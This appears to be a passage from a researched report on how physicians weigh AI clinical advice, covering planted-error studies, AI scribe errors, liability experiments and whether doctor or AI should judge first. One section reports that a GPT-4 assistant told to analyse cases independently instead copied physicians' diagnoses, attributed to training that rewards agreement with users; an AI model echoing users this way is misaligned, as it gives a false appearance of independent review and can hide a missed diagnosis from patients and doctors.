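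Seven of the 228 physicians wrote that the AI had made them think harder or reassess the patient, and five of the seven had received a single recommendation. One wrote of feeling that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision." These comments suggest a plausible explanation for the result, but seven responses are weak evidence, and the researchers added the analysis of adjacent plans after they had collected the data. Other experiments still need to confirm the explanation.

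#### Why they still followed the AI more often

Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation chose exactly that plan in 26.8 percent of decisions, compared with 8.0 percent for unaided physicians. The increase did not differ significantly between good and poor advice, so physicians showed no clear sign of being selective about adopting a recommendation whole, although they were selective about adjusting it.

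The way the AI presented its advice may help explain this. It supported each recommendation with the same kind of reason, that similar patients had died less often under this plan, and physicians could not examine those 100 patients to check that they were similar. The cases were also uncertain enough to make almost any plan defensible, so a physician torn between several plans had little reason to resist the one the AI recommended. Unaided physicians chose nearly eight different plans per case on average, and the expert panel had to discuss 28 of its 88 ratings because its members disagreed so widely.

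The other formats led to different mistakes. Physicians who saw two or three options chose one of them in 38.5 percent of decisions, compared with 15.6 percent without AI, again with no significant difference between good and poor advice. Those who saw a list of plans to avoid mostly behaved like unaided physicians, except when the list wrongly included a good treatment. They then chose the listed plans 4.1 percent of the time instead of 15.5 percent. A wrong warning can therefore stop physicians from considering the right answer, much as premature closure does.

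#### Treatment and diagnosis

The participants were well placed to judge the AI's advice independently. They had volunteered for a study about AI, most worked in academic hospitals, and 78 percent rated themselves as experts in treating sepsis. The task also made it easy to follow the advice only in part, because treatment can be adjusted by degree. A physician can give less fluid than the AI recommends or start one vasopressor instead of two, and will often end up with a plan close to a good one.

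A doctor can rarely settle on something partway between two diagnoses. If the AI diagnoses Ruth with heart failure when she has a pulmonary embolism, no diagnosis lies halfway between the two. Her doctor could still follow the advice only in part, by treating her for heart failure while ordering a scan to look for a clot. A trial that scored only the final diagnosis would record that doctor as having followed the AI, although the scan would find the embolism.

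## Whether later evidence and a second look undo the first answer

If Ruth Dobbs's doctor orders the scan, it will show the clot and overturn the diagnosis of heart failure. Most evidence that arrives after a first answer is weaker. Ruth may breathe a little more easily after a night of oxygen and water tablets, which would seem to support heart failure, but oxygen also helps patients with an embolism. A senior physician who reads a finished note at sign-off may get no new evidence.

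### Sixty patients and a label that meant nothing

Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, tested whether physicians abandon an AI's wrong classification when the results of their own treatment contradict it. They recruited physicians through the online research platform Prolific and analysed answers from 105 in one experiment and 118 in another.

Each physician imagined treating 60 patients, one at a time, for an invented disease with a drug still under development. According to the instructions, an AI had classified the patients by their sensitivity to the drug. Thirty were labeled "highly sensitive" and 30 "lowly sensitive". For each patient, the physician saw only the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

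The labels had no bearing on recovery in either experiment. In the first, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. In the second, 70 percent recovered either way, so the drug was useless. At the end, the physicians rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The researchers took the difference between the two recovery rates as the correct answer, which was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

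| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Lowly sensitive" patients | Correct rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share of patients treated | 89.3% | 55.7% | |
| Working drug: judged effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 | 50 |
| Useless drug: share of patients treated | 78.3% | 36.8% | |
| Useless drug: judged effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 | 0 |

With the working drug, the average physician left about 13 of the 30 "lowly sensitive" patients untreated. Treatment would have raised each patient's chance of recovery from 20 to 70 percent, so the label led to between six and seven fewer recoveries in that group.

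The physicians' choices also distorted the evidence they saw. Because they gave the effective drug to more of the "highly sensitive" patients, about 65 percent of that group recovered, compared with about 48 percent of the other group. Anyone who compared the groups without accounting for who received the drug would have thought the AI was right. Ruth's doctors have the same problem when they order only tests for heart failure.

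That explanation doesn't work for the useless drug, because patients in both groups recovered equally often whatever the physicians did. The physicians still rated it 20 points higher for the "highly sensitive" patients. In the other group, they could fairly compare about 11 treated patients with 19 untreated ones, who recovered at the same rate, yet they gave the drug 47 points out of 100. Vinas and colleagues call this an illusion of causality, which tends to arise when recovery is common with or without treatment. Some physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, since the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments. But treated patients recovered equally often in the two groups, so this would not explain the gap between the groups' ratings.

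We can use Bayes' rule to estimate roughly how much the physicians should have learned. Suppose "lowly sensitive" meant a 40 percent chance of recovery with the drug (an invented figure) instead of 70 percent. The average physician gave the working drug to about 17 of these patients and saw about 12 recover. That result is about 26 times as likely if the label is meaningless as if it is right. A physician who started out 90 percent sure of the label should have ended with odds of nearly 3 to 1 against it. Physicians in the first experiment rated how reliable the AI had been at an average of 3.65 out of 5, which is above neutral. Neither that rating nor their general attitude to AI predicted which patients they had treated.

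Following the labels may have been sensible at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease and had not been told whether the AI had passed any tests, and doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. Vinas and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate bias from reasonable deference, but they find the effectiveness ratings harder to excuse because the physicians had just seen the results they were rating. The problem is probably not specific to AI, since members of the public made the same mistakes in an earlier study by the same team, using labels that did not come from an AI.

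The experiments concern belief in a treatment, so they bear only indirectly on diagnosis. Participants had no history to take or examination to do, and because the disease was invented, they could not draw on the kind of knowledge that protected the better-informed residents in Mamede's experiments. They also reported their own profession and had only two options for each patient. The task was easier than hospital work in one respect, because these physicians got 60 clear results in one sitting, whereas Ruth's doctor must wait hours to see how a single patient responds, and the response may be ambiguous.

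### Planted errors in drafted messages

A reviewer who approves an AI's draft usually gets no such feedback. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a 2025 experiment, published in npj Digital Medicine, in which 20 primary care doctors reviewed and edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four of the drafts contained significant errors. One misspelled a drug name, one gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, one overlooked urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and one mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

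At least 65 percent of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. At most 35 percent caught any single error, which is close to the weaker reviewer's detection rate in the earlier calculation of repeated checks. Between 35 and 45 percent sent the faulty drafts unedited, so at least 20 percent edited each faulty draft and still left the error in. A record of edits is therefore poor evidence that anyone has checked the substance. Afterwards, 90 percent said they trusted the AI's performance, and 75 percent thought the drafts were safe to use.

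Most doctors missed most of the errors, so the doctors' review usually failed as a safeguard. The detection rates do not measure how much harm the drafts did, because some of these doctors might also have missed the ketoacidosis when writing their own replies.

The researchers had planted both false statements and omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the doctors caught about a quarter to a third of each. This counts against the common claim that omissions are harder for people to spot. But these omissions were unusually easy to check, because the parent's message described the child's symptoms and the doctor only had to compare it with the reply. Five of the 20 doctors did so successfully.

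### What a reviewer would have to look at

Most omissions are harder to check than that. A reviewer can find an error only by comparing the draft with something else, and the basis for comparison varies.

| Error in the draft | What would reveal it |
|---|---|
| A physical examination in the note of a telephone call | The draft itself |
| A treatment nobody gave, or an invented reason for a higher dose | The source record |
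| A scan the doctor discussed but the note leaves out | The doctor's memory of the visit |
| A symptom the interpreter never passed on | The patient |
| Ruth's knee operation | The patient, or the other hospital's files |

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial AI scribes, programs that draft a note from a conversation. Two of the three included physical examinations in their notes on telephone calls. A reader who knows the consultation was by telephone can recognize this error without checking another source.

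A false report of treatment is also fairly easy to catch if the reviewer has the record. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, six physicians edited AI-drafted discharge notes, one of which described a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five deleted the claim, and the least experienced left it in. One error and six physicians are too few to estimate a detection rate.

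An invented reason can be harder to notice than an invented splint, because it sounds like something a doctor would write. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, an AI summary gave "worsening control" as the reason for an increase in a patient's diabetes medication. The full record showed that the doctor had raised the dose because the patient tolerated the lower one, and that the blood test of diabetic control hadn't been done yet. The clinician caught the mistake after going back to the full record, which a summary is supposed to make unnecessary.

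The doctor who conducted a visit is in the best position to review its note. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, asked 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, to rate drafts of their own visits, usually on the same day. Across 356 notes, the physicians found omissions in 18 percent, invented content in 11.5 percent, and real remarks that the AI had misattributed or wrongly included in 9.3 percent. They judged that 5.3 percent of the notes contained an error that could do serious harm if uncorrected. The serious omissions included a CT scan the doctor had discussed and a patient's account of weight loss and fatigue. These figures cover only the errors the physicians noticed, and a reviewer who had not been in the room would have had little chance of noticing the omissions.

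According to the software company's records, available for 960 of the pilot's notes, physicians left 14.9 percent of the notes unedited and changed a median of 9 percent of the words. Neither figure is alarming in itself, since two-thirds of the rated notes had nothing wrong with them. The differences between physicians are more informative. One changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent, and the quality of their drafts is unlikely to have varied that much.

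Estimates of how often drafts contain errors depend heavily on who checks them and what instructions they follow. In *One note in three*, one AI model searched for errors, then the same model and one from another company tried to refute the important ones, with a third model breaking ties. After this process, 31.3 percent of notes had at least one confirmed error. Two clinicians later upheld 32 of 33 sampled findings. But when Fox and colleagues changed only the checking models' instruction, making it more lenient, the share of suspected errors that the models confirmed rose from 9.3 to 79 percent. Omissions made up 23 percent of the confirmed errors, compared with 54 to 86 percent in audits by human reviewers. The share of notes with omissions differed less, at 15.4 percent compared with 18 percent at Davis.

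Doctors also leave information out of notes. The discharge study found six omissions in 50 AI drafts, but 21 of the 36 notes its physicians had written by hand for the same cases omitted the same item. The researchers concluded that most of these details mattered little. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* also compared 98 clinician-written notes with transcripts of the consultations, and every note had at least one material discrepancy. A review cited in *For the record* found AI less likely than clinicians to omit information, though more likely to invent it. An omission by AI may still be harder to catch at sign-off, because doctors may remember less of a visit when they did not write the note.

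#### Errors that only the patient could correct

Even a careful doctor with a good memory will miss some errors in a note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two scribes on simulated consultations that contained 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Errors in interpreting the patient's words reached the note more often (eight and ten times out of ten) than errors in interpreting the clinician's words (two or three times out of ten). In one case, the patient mentioned not hearing well and the interpreter left it out. A clinician checking the note from memory would not notice the omission, because they never heard the remark.

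An unasked question has the same effect. *Use of a Medical Communication Framework* examined AI-drafted replies to 139 general messages from patients and found that 37 percent had shortcomings in information gathering, including a failure to ask suitable follow-up questions. Shryock reports in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one* that a Dartmouth analysis of 146,000 real message conversations found that AI drafts frequently skipped such questions. Like the summary of Ruth's intake interview, a reply that omits them may contain no false statement for the doctor to correct.

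Once someone has signed a note, errors in it become even harder to trace. Sorin and Klang (2026), in *AI Scribe Safety*, point out that later notes copy earlier ones, referrals summarise them, and other AI tools use them as input. They want researchers to follow errors from the visit through these stages and record whether anyone corrected them and whether they affected care. The studies of drafts described here mostly end when the note is signed.

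### Radiologists with the image in front of them

Radiologists who edit a drafted report have the image on the screen beside it. If reviewers fail mainly because evidence is missing, radiologists should do well, and in ordinary practice they seem to. According to HealthDay's *Generative AI model for draft radiological reporting improves documentation efficiency*, radiologists averaged 160 seconds per study with AI drafts and 189 seconds without them. Colleagues who reviewed 800 studies found no difference in accuracy between reports written with AI drafts and those written without them.

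But an average over 800 studies can hide a rare problem. If 2 percent of drafts contained a serious error, 800 drafted reports would include only 16 with such an error, too few to show whether radiologists let more errors through than they would have made themselves.

AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a study of breast X-rays that looked at the AI's errors separately. When the AI gave no warning about a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers found fell from 71 to 39 percent. The researchers also tracked the readers' eyes and found that they looked at these cancers less often and for less time. The deciding evidence was already on the screen, so better records could not have helped. The readers missed it at least partly because they looked elsewhere, which is close to a direct observation of premature closure.

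Reviewers may also check less as they get used to a program. *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*, in Radiology Business, describes a study in which radiologists approved a growing proportion of AI-drafted chest X-ray reports without revision over time. The researchers took this as a sign of growing confidence, but the approval rate doesn't show whether the drafts were good enough to justify it.

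### The time it takes to check

Careful checking uses up much of the time that AI drafting saves. In simulations that *For the record* reviews, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note, which adds up to 90 minutes a day for a doctor who sees 20 patients. In the radiology study, AI drafts saved 29 seconds per report, so a radiologist who spent an extra half-minute looking for omissions would have saved no time.

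AI can also create unnecessary reading. A New York health system generated draft replies to every patient message, including the 80 percent that never received a reply, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The 75 clinicians used 19.4 percent of the drafts. Low use protects patients from faulty drafts, but it also means that clinicians read many drafts for no benefit and will probably learn to skim.

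Clinicians often have the least time to check the visits that most need it. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, 38 percent of the British general practitioners using AI scribes reported more errors when several patients or carers were in the room, and 35 percent reported more when the patient had a complex medical history.

### What jurors think of doctors who disagree with AI

A reviewer who does find a possible error must then decide whether to overrule the AI, and the law may influence that choice. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, an Axios article from November, reports on experiments with mock jurors. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes the main one. More than 1,300 members of the public read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed and another who had missed an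 abnormality in the chest, and decided whether each was liable. The researchers varied what the jurors learned about AI. For the brain bleed, they sided with the patient as follows:

| What jurors read | Sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| No mention of AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors learned how often the AI's all-clears are wrong | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed and the radiologist disagreed | 73% |

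In the chest case, where a radiologist missed a lung cancer, 79 percent of jurors sided with the patient when the AI had detected it. Jurors who learned the AI's error rate were more lenient toward the radiologist in this case too.

A radiologist who knows these figures has a reason to act on every alarm. If she wrongly dismisses one, a jury will probably blame her, whereas she loses little by ordering an unnecessary follow-up scan, which the patient and insurer pay for. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, worries that this will lead to more defensive medicine.

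Ruth's senior physician is in a different position, because the AI has raised no alarm about a clot. Jurors were no harsher on a radiologist who made the same mistake as the AI than on one who made it without AI. Fear of a lawsuit therefore gives a doctor a strong reason to heed an AI's warning but little extra reason to look for what the AI has missed. Legal pressure may make doctors less likely to ignore a warning without reducing premature closure.

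*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar preference for agreeing with AI in the United States and Germany. The study's 2,808 participants read about a cancer patient harmed by a chemotherapy dose. The AI had recommended either the standard dose or a nonstandard one, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was from 1 to 7. When the AI recommended the standard dose, Americans gave doctors 5.45 for accepting the advice and 4.74 for rejecting it. German physicians, whose opinions matter because German courts rely on medical experts, gave 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the nonstandard dose, ratings did not differ meaningfully between doctors who accepted the advice and those who rejected it.

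A doctor who rejected the standard dose also departed from standard care, so disagreeing with the AI explains only part of the lower rating. The American results allow a cleaner comparison because the dose was nonstandard in both cases. It seemed more reasonable when the AI had recommended it (5.16) than when the doctor chose it against the AI's advice (4.74).

These were brief written cases without lawyers, expert witnesses or deliberation, and there are few real judgments to compare them with. The results may still affect care if doctors believe them. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to shield clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. Depending on its wording, such a law might mainly protect doctors who followed a faulty AI and do less for those who overruled a correct one.

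Doctors can reduce their liability risk without a new law. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* describes a follow-up by the same group, in which 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who dismissed a correct AI alarm. Nearly 75 percent thought a radiologist who read the scan once, with the AI's result already available, had failed in the duty of care, compared with 53 percent for one who read it both before and after seeing that result. The patient suffered the same brain damage in both versions, so the second reading made jurors less likely to blame the radiologist but didn't help the patient.

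### Telling doctors who is responsible

If doctors check carelessly because they feel the AI shares the blame, making them fully responsible should help. Liu and Wu (2026) tested this in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* with 105 physicians in China and analysed the results of 96. For each of ten vignettes from the national licensing examination, physicians recorded a first diagnosis and then saw the diagnosis and reasoning of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. They could revise their answer if the two diagnoses differed.

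The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to four groups. The first read nothing about responsibility. The second read that physicians were fully responsible, and the third read that physicians and the AI's developers shared responsibility equally. The fourth had a "dynamic" arrangement, in which physicians saw reminders of accountability when they and the AI disagreed.

| Arrangement | Final diagnoses correct | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1, lower is better) |
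|---|---|---|
| Nothing about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.150 |
| Physician fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | 0.040 |

Physicians who read that they were fully responsible for the diagnosis showed no detectable difference in accuracy from those who read nothing about responsibility. This is a problem for the many rules that rely on a clinician's final signature. Sharing responsibility equally clearly left physicians too sure or too unsure of their answers. It may also have lowered accuracy, although that difference could be due to chance. Liu and Wu suspect that sharing responsibility made people less careful, but they did not measure how responsible anyone felt.

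The success of the dynamic arrangement needs confirmation. Each group had only 24 physicians, who knew which arrangement they were working under. The trial had a prespecified analysis but was entered in a clinical registry only afterwards. Simple randomisation followed by nine exclusions would leave exactly 24 physicians in every group only about once in 900 attempts, so the platform may have recruited to a quota.

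Physicians with equal and dynamic responsibility made about equally accurate first diagnoses and changed them about equally often, yet their final accuracy differed by 22 percentage points. The dynamic group must have been much better at telling when to change. A reminder at the moment of disagreement might prompt a doctor to reread the case, but it is puzzling that a sentence on a screen would have such a large effect.

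Even if the method holds up, it works only when the physician and the AI disagree. When their diagnoses matched, the software went straight to the next case. A doctor who had also diagnosed Ruth with heart failure would have seen no reminder or invitation to reconsider.

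## Whether it matters who judges first

The physicians in Liu and Wu's trial recorded a diagnosis before they saw the AI's. A judgement that a doctor makes before seeing the AI's output is an *independent first read*. People who distrust late review recommend it, and some would require it, because a doctor who has already worked through the case can compare the AI's output with their own assessment.

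Having the AI judge first may also have an advantage. A doctor who has already written down "heart failure" may defend it, so an AI that mentions pulmonary embolism a minute later may have little effect. If the AI goes first, the doctor at least starts with embolism on the list. The better order may therefore depend on whether the doctor or the AI is more likely to be wrong, and on how readily each changes an answer.

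### Seventy physicians and two orders

Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders directly in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026). Of the 70 US physicians who took part, nearly all worked in internal medicine and 39 were still in training. Each had an hour to diagnose up to six vignettes, using the same cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues. The AI was a version of GPT-4 with detailed instructions for working with a physician.

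In the AI-first group, physicians pasted the vignette into the program and could read its five ranked diagnoses and seven suggested next steps before answering. In the AI-second group, physicians first answered using ordinary reference works, then pasted in the vignette and their answers. The program was supposed to analyse the case independently, show where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis. The physicians then kept or revised their answers.

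| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary reference works | 75% |
| Physicians with AI second | 82% |
| Physicians with AI first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

The paper's abstract gives the AI's score as 90 percent rather than 87, but both figures describe the same 30 answers, five for each vignette. The 87 percent appears to be the average and the 90 percent a rounded median, since the discussion section gives a median of 89.5. The physicians' scores are averages, so 87 percent is the fairer comparison. The paper reports no significant difference between the AI alone and the physicians who used it.

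No separate group worked without AI. The 75 percent is the AI-second physicians' score on their own first answers, so their rise to 82 percent includes any benefit of looking at the case again. The AI-first physicians were different people. Their group had only 27 physicians and the other had 43, because the researchers assigned whole sessions of up to five physicians to one order or the other.

Physicians gained more from AI in Everett and colleagues' trial than in Goh's. Everett and colleagues credit the program's design, since GPT-4 alone did about equally well in both trials. Their participants were also more used to AI. Only 8 percent had never used generative AI, compared with 32 percent in Goh's trial. The procedure may also have mattered, because every physician who followed it saw a full analysis, whereas Goh's physicians had to think of their own questions.

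#### How much the order mattered

The AI-first group scored three points higher overall, but the difference was not significant (95 percent confidence interval, 1.7 points lower to 7.6 points higher). The researchers planned a trial large enough to detect a 10-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one that would matter in a hospital. Still, the interval suggests that, with an AI this accurate, judging first did not improve the physicians' scores by much, if at all.

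The order seemed to matter more for the final diagnosis and next steps, which together were worth four of the 19 points. On these, the AI-first group scored 8.9 percentage points higher (interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a point per case. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the researchers used a test that treats every case as independent, although each physician contributed three or four. The groups did about equally well at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis.

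In the AI-second group, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of 146 cases after physicians read the AI's analysis and fell in 12, or 8 percent. Eleven of the 12 fell by one point, which could mean a vaguer diagnosis or a weaker next step. The 12 cases resemble negative consultations, and their share is close to the 7 percent that Rosbach and colleagues found among pathology experts.

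Nobody can make the same count for the AI-first group, because those physicians never recorded an answer of their own. A hospital that always shows the AI's answer first can't make that count either.

The trial also doesn't show how the order affects physicians when the AI is wrong, because the researchers planted no errors. The AI made some mistakes of its own. One physician noticed that it had described a patient with a temperature of 99.6°F as having a fever. But on average it scored 12 points higher than physicians working without it. With an AI that good, the order that makes physicians follow it more will usually look better. To find out which order is safer, a trial would have to test both with errors like those in Qazi's trial.

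An independent first read also takes time. The AI-first group averaged 631 seconds per case and the AI-second group 688, a difference that could be due to chance. Six physicians in the AI-second group did not follow the instructions. Without them, that group's average rose to 723 seconds, about a minute and a half longer than the AI-first group's.

### The AI's own first read

The program was instructed to finish its own analysis before considering the physician's answers. The transcripts suggested that it often did not, so Everett and colleagues ran the analysis that Bihorac cites, using 29 cases from each group, drawn from two of the vignettes. The program's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48 percent of AI-second cases and 3 percent of AI-first cases. In the AI-first cases, the program had not seen any physician's answers, so the researchers compared its lists with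 the first answers of physicians in the other group. For next steps, the overlap was complete in 52 percent of AI-second cases and 24 percent of AI-first cases.

The analysis is small, and the researchers thought of it only after seeing the transcripts, but a difference of 14 cases to one is hard to attribute to chance.

The program lists five diagnoses, so if three repeat the physician's, at most two can be new. Suppose Ruth Dobbs's doctor pastes in heart failure, a chest infection and asthma, and the program repeats all three. The embolism then has to be one of the other two diagnoses to make the list. The doctor judged first to keep an independent view, but pasting in those diagnoses meant that the program's list was no longer independent.

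Copying also complicates the comparison between the two orders. The AI-second physicians may have gained less partly because the advice they received was less independent, not only because they had already committed to an answer. The trial can't separate these explanations.

Models copy clinicians partly because training rewards agreement with users. This can help or harm, as the title of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) indicates. The paper includes instructions for an assistant that first asks clinicians whether they want to share their own assessment. If they decline, the assistant has nothing to copy. Software could keep both assessments independent by saving the AI's analysis before sending it the physician's. This should be more reliable than asking a model to ignore text it has already received.

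### Reading order in radiology

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) studied the question of order in radiology before LLMs were in common use. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked each of 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's predictions together with the image, and eight saw them only after giving a provisional answer, which they could then change.

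The AI displayed a confidence level for every finding and added a red flag when its confidence reached 60 percent. A finding at 61 percent is hardly more likely to be real than one at 59 percent, so a sudden jump in the radiologists' answers at that point must be mostly due to the flag. Judging first cut the flag's influence by about half, since the jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the AI's predictions at once and 11 points for those who gave their own answers before seeing them.

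The difference came mostly from findings that weren't urgent. When the AI flagged a finding that needed immediate care, 67 percent of the answers in the first group and 65 percent in the second agreed with it. The radiologists may have looked more carefully where a mistake would be dangerous.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after a provisional answer |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed when the AI flagged a finding | 71% | 65% |
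| Correct, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Correct when the AI was right (clearer findings only) | 96% | 94% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong (clearer findings only) | 62% | 66% |
| Images for which they called the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The third and fourth rows cover findings on which radiologists seldom disagree, where the researchers could be most confident of the right answer. The results in both rows fit the prediction that an early AI answer helps when it is right and harms when it is wrong. But with so few radiologists, both differences could be due to chance.

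If the figures are taken at face value, they show how the better order depends on the AI's accuracy. Let *p* be the share of findings on which the AI is right. Showing its answer at once gains two points on those findings and loses four on the rest, so it produces more correct answers overall when:

2*p* > 4(1 − *p*)

This is true whenever *p* is above two-thirds. The AI in the experiment was right on 94 percent of all findings, so showing its answer immediately should have been slightly better on average, and it was. But the formula counts every mistake equally. A hospital might accept a slightly lower average score if an independent first read prevented a few errors as serious as a missed embolism.

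#### Radiologists who kept their first answer

The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's predictions, equivalent to about 5 percent of the answers that had disagreed with the AI. The AI was more accurate than they were, so they probably rejected much correct advice. An independent first read can therefore also cause premature closure, in which the doctor settles on an answer and treats what follows as an interruption. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people are reluctant to stop and reopen finished work.

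Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions at once were more likely to want a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. For critical findings that they saw and the AI did not flag, they asked for one 22 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent in the other group. These rates varied widely between individuals.

The participants saw one X-ray per dog and no clinical history, and they knew that no animal's treatment depended on their answers. They also had to check 33 findings per image against a percentage and a flag, with no reasons given. Doctors seem more willing to change an answer when the AI's output includes an explanation. In Everett's trial, 14 of the 43 AI-second physicians didn't chat with the program beyond the required steps, but all 14 changed something in their answers.

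Doctors also changed their answers often in *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (Huang, Ling and colleagues, 2026). Five junior specialists diagnosed 82 difficult cases of hormonal disease, then diagnosed them again after seeing the output of an AI called PULSE. PULSE ranked the correct diagnosis first in 57 percent of cases, compared with 35 percent for junior specialists on their own. When a specialist's first diagnosis was wrong and differed from PULSE's, the specialist corrected it 35 to 47 percent of the time, depending on the person. The specialists also sometimes adopted PULSE's errors.

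The diseases were rare, and the specialists may have known they lacked the knowledge to judge them well. The radiologists were doing familiar work and had less reason to doubt themselves. If so, an independent first read is most likely to make doctors ignore an AI on routine cases, and Ruth's case would have looked routine.

Doctors who judge a case before seeing the AI's answer may also lose the protection of that first read once they forget it. The pathology experts in Rosbach's study had judged every image without AI two weeks earlier, yet the AI's bad predictions still influenced them.

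#### A larger dataset that cannot settle the order

In *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, Martin (2026) reanalysed data on 227 radiologists who had read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. Their average accuracy was 90.6 percent with AI and 90.1 percent without. The study is 12 times the size of Fogliato's, but it can't show which order is better.

The data come from three experimental designs. In one, 35 radiologists read 50 cases without AI and then reviewed the same cases with it. This resembles an independent first read, but the radiologists had the AI only when they looked at a case a second time, so nobody can tell whether the AI or the second look improved their answers. The experiment also appears to have included some radiologists who saw the AI's prediction immediately and others who saw it later, but the public data don't identify them.

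The reanalysis is more useful for showing who gains from AI. Martin compared each radiologist's average confidence without AI with their actual accuracy. A radiologist who is right 90 percent of the time and 92 percent confident on average has a gap of two points. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those with smaller gaps improved more with AI. The association was modest, about half a percentage point of accuracy for a typical difference in gap, and it doesn't prove that better self-knowledge caused the improvement. That explanation would make sense, though, because a doctor who knows which of her answers are shaky also knows where to take advice. That would be a reason to record the doctor's confidence along with the first diagnosis.

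### When the AI reaches the patient first

In all these experiments, the researchers decided when the doctor saw the AI's answer. But a chatbot that a patient consults at home may influence the visit even if the doctor never sees its output. An experiment in China varied what patients heard before a visit and measured what their doctors did.

*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment conducted with a large public hospital in Sichuan in June and early July 2025. The researchers randomly offered half of the patients who booked online with 117 participating physicians free access to a medical chatbot, typically about a day before the appointment. The main comparison covers 11,666 completed visits. Patients with access used the chatbot before 17.1 percent of their visits.

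| | Average without regard to access | Effect of offering access |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | 87% | −4.6 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 points |

These effects are averages over everyone with access to the chatbot, including the large majority who never opened it. If the offer affected only those who used the chatbot, dividing by the 17 percent take-up gives the effect of using it. By that estimate, using it lowered the chance of a prescription by about 27 percentage points and raised the chance of a test by about 16 points. The estimate applies only to patients who would accept such an offer, and users tended to be younger, male and employed.

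#### What the chatbot told patients

The chatbot's advice was consistent with the change in care. It mentioned diagnostic tests in 58 percent of its replies, although patients had brought them up in only 8.5 percent of their messages. When it mentioned tests, it recommended them without caution 95 percent of the time. It mentioned medication about as often but usually added a warning, and it recommended antibiotics without caution only 8 percent of the time.

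Chen and colleagues sent the patients' opening messages to six widely used AI models and found the same tendency in all of them. They attribute it to developers' fear of liability, because a drug that harms a patient could lead to a lawsuit, while the patient or insurer pays for an unnecessary test. They did not test this motive directly. The models differed considerably in how cautious they were about medication, which suggests that developers' choices contribute.

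Two-thirds of the patients' messages described symptoms and asked for a diagnosis or cause. Many patients therefore probably arrived with an explanation as well as a view on tests and drugs. Of the users who answered a survey, 81 percent said they had told their doctor about using the chatbot.

#### Doctors who listen to patients

The effect depended on the doctor. After the experiment, the researchers asked physicians whether medical knowledge that patients get from outside sources is helpful to them. They classed those who answered "very helpful" as open.

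| Effect of offering access | Open physicians | Other physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Visits with a prescription | −10.4 points | −3.5 points |
| Visits with a diagnostic test | +9.4 points | +0.7 points |

Almost all of the increase in testing came from open physicians. Prescribing also fell most among them, but it fell significantly among the others too. The difference may arise because a patient can decline a drug whatever the doctor's attitude, but usually needs the doctor's agreement to get a test. The physicians described their attitudes after a month of seeing these patients, so the experience may have influenced some of their answers.

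Openness to patients is normally a virtue in diagnosis, and Ruth's doctor would have done better with more of it. The experiment suggests that it also gives a patient's chatbot more influence over care. The visits averaged only about nine minutes, so doctors had little time to find out which parts of the patient's account came from the AI.

The experiment measured the care patients received, not whether their diagnoses were correct. Fewer antibiotics may be an improvement in a hospital system that overprescribes them, but some patients may have missed a drug they needed. Extra tests can find a disease the doctor had not considered, or only add to the cost. Patients with access were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, a difference of borderline statistical significance. This might be because they were better treated or because they were less inclined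 to come back.

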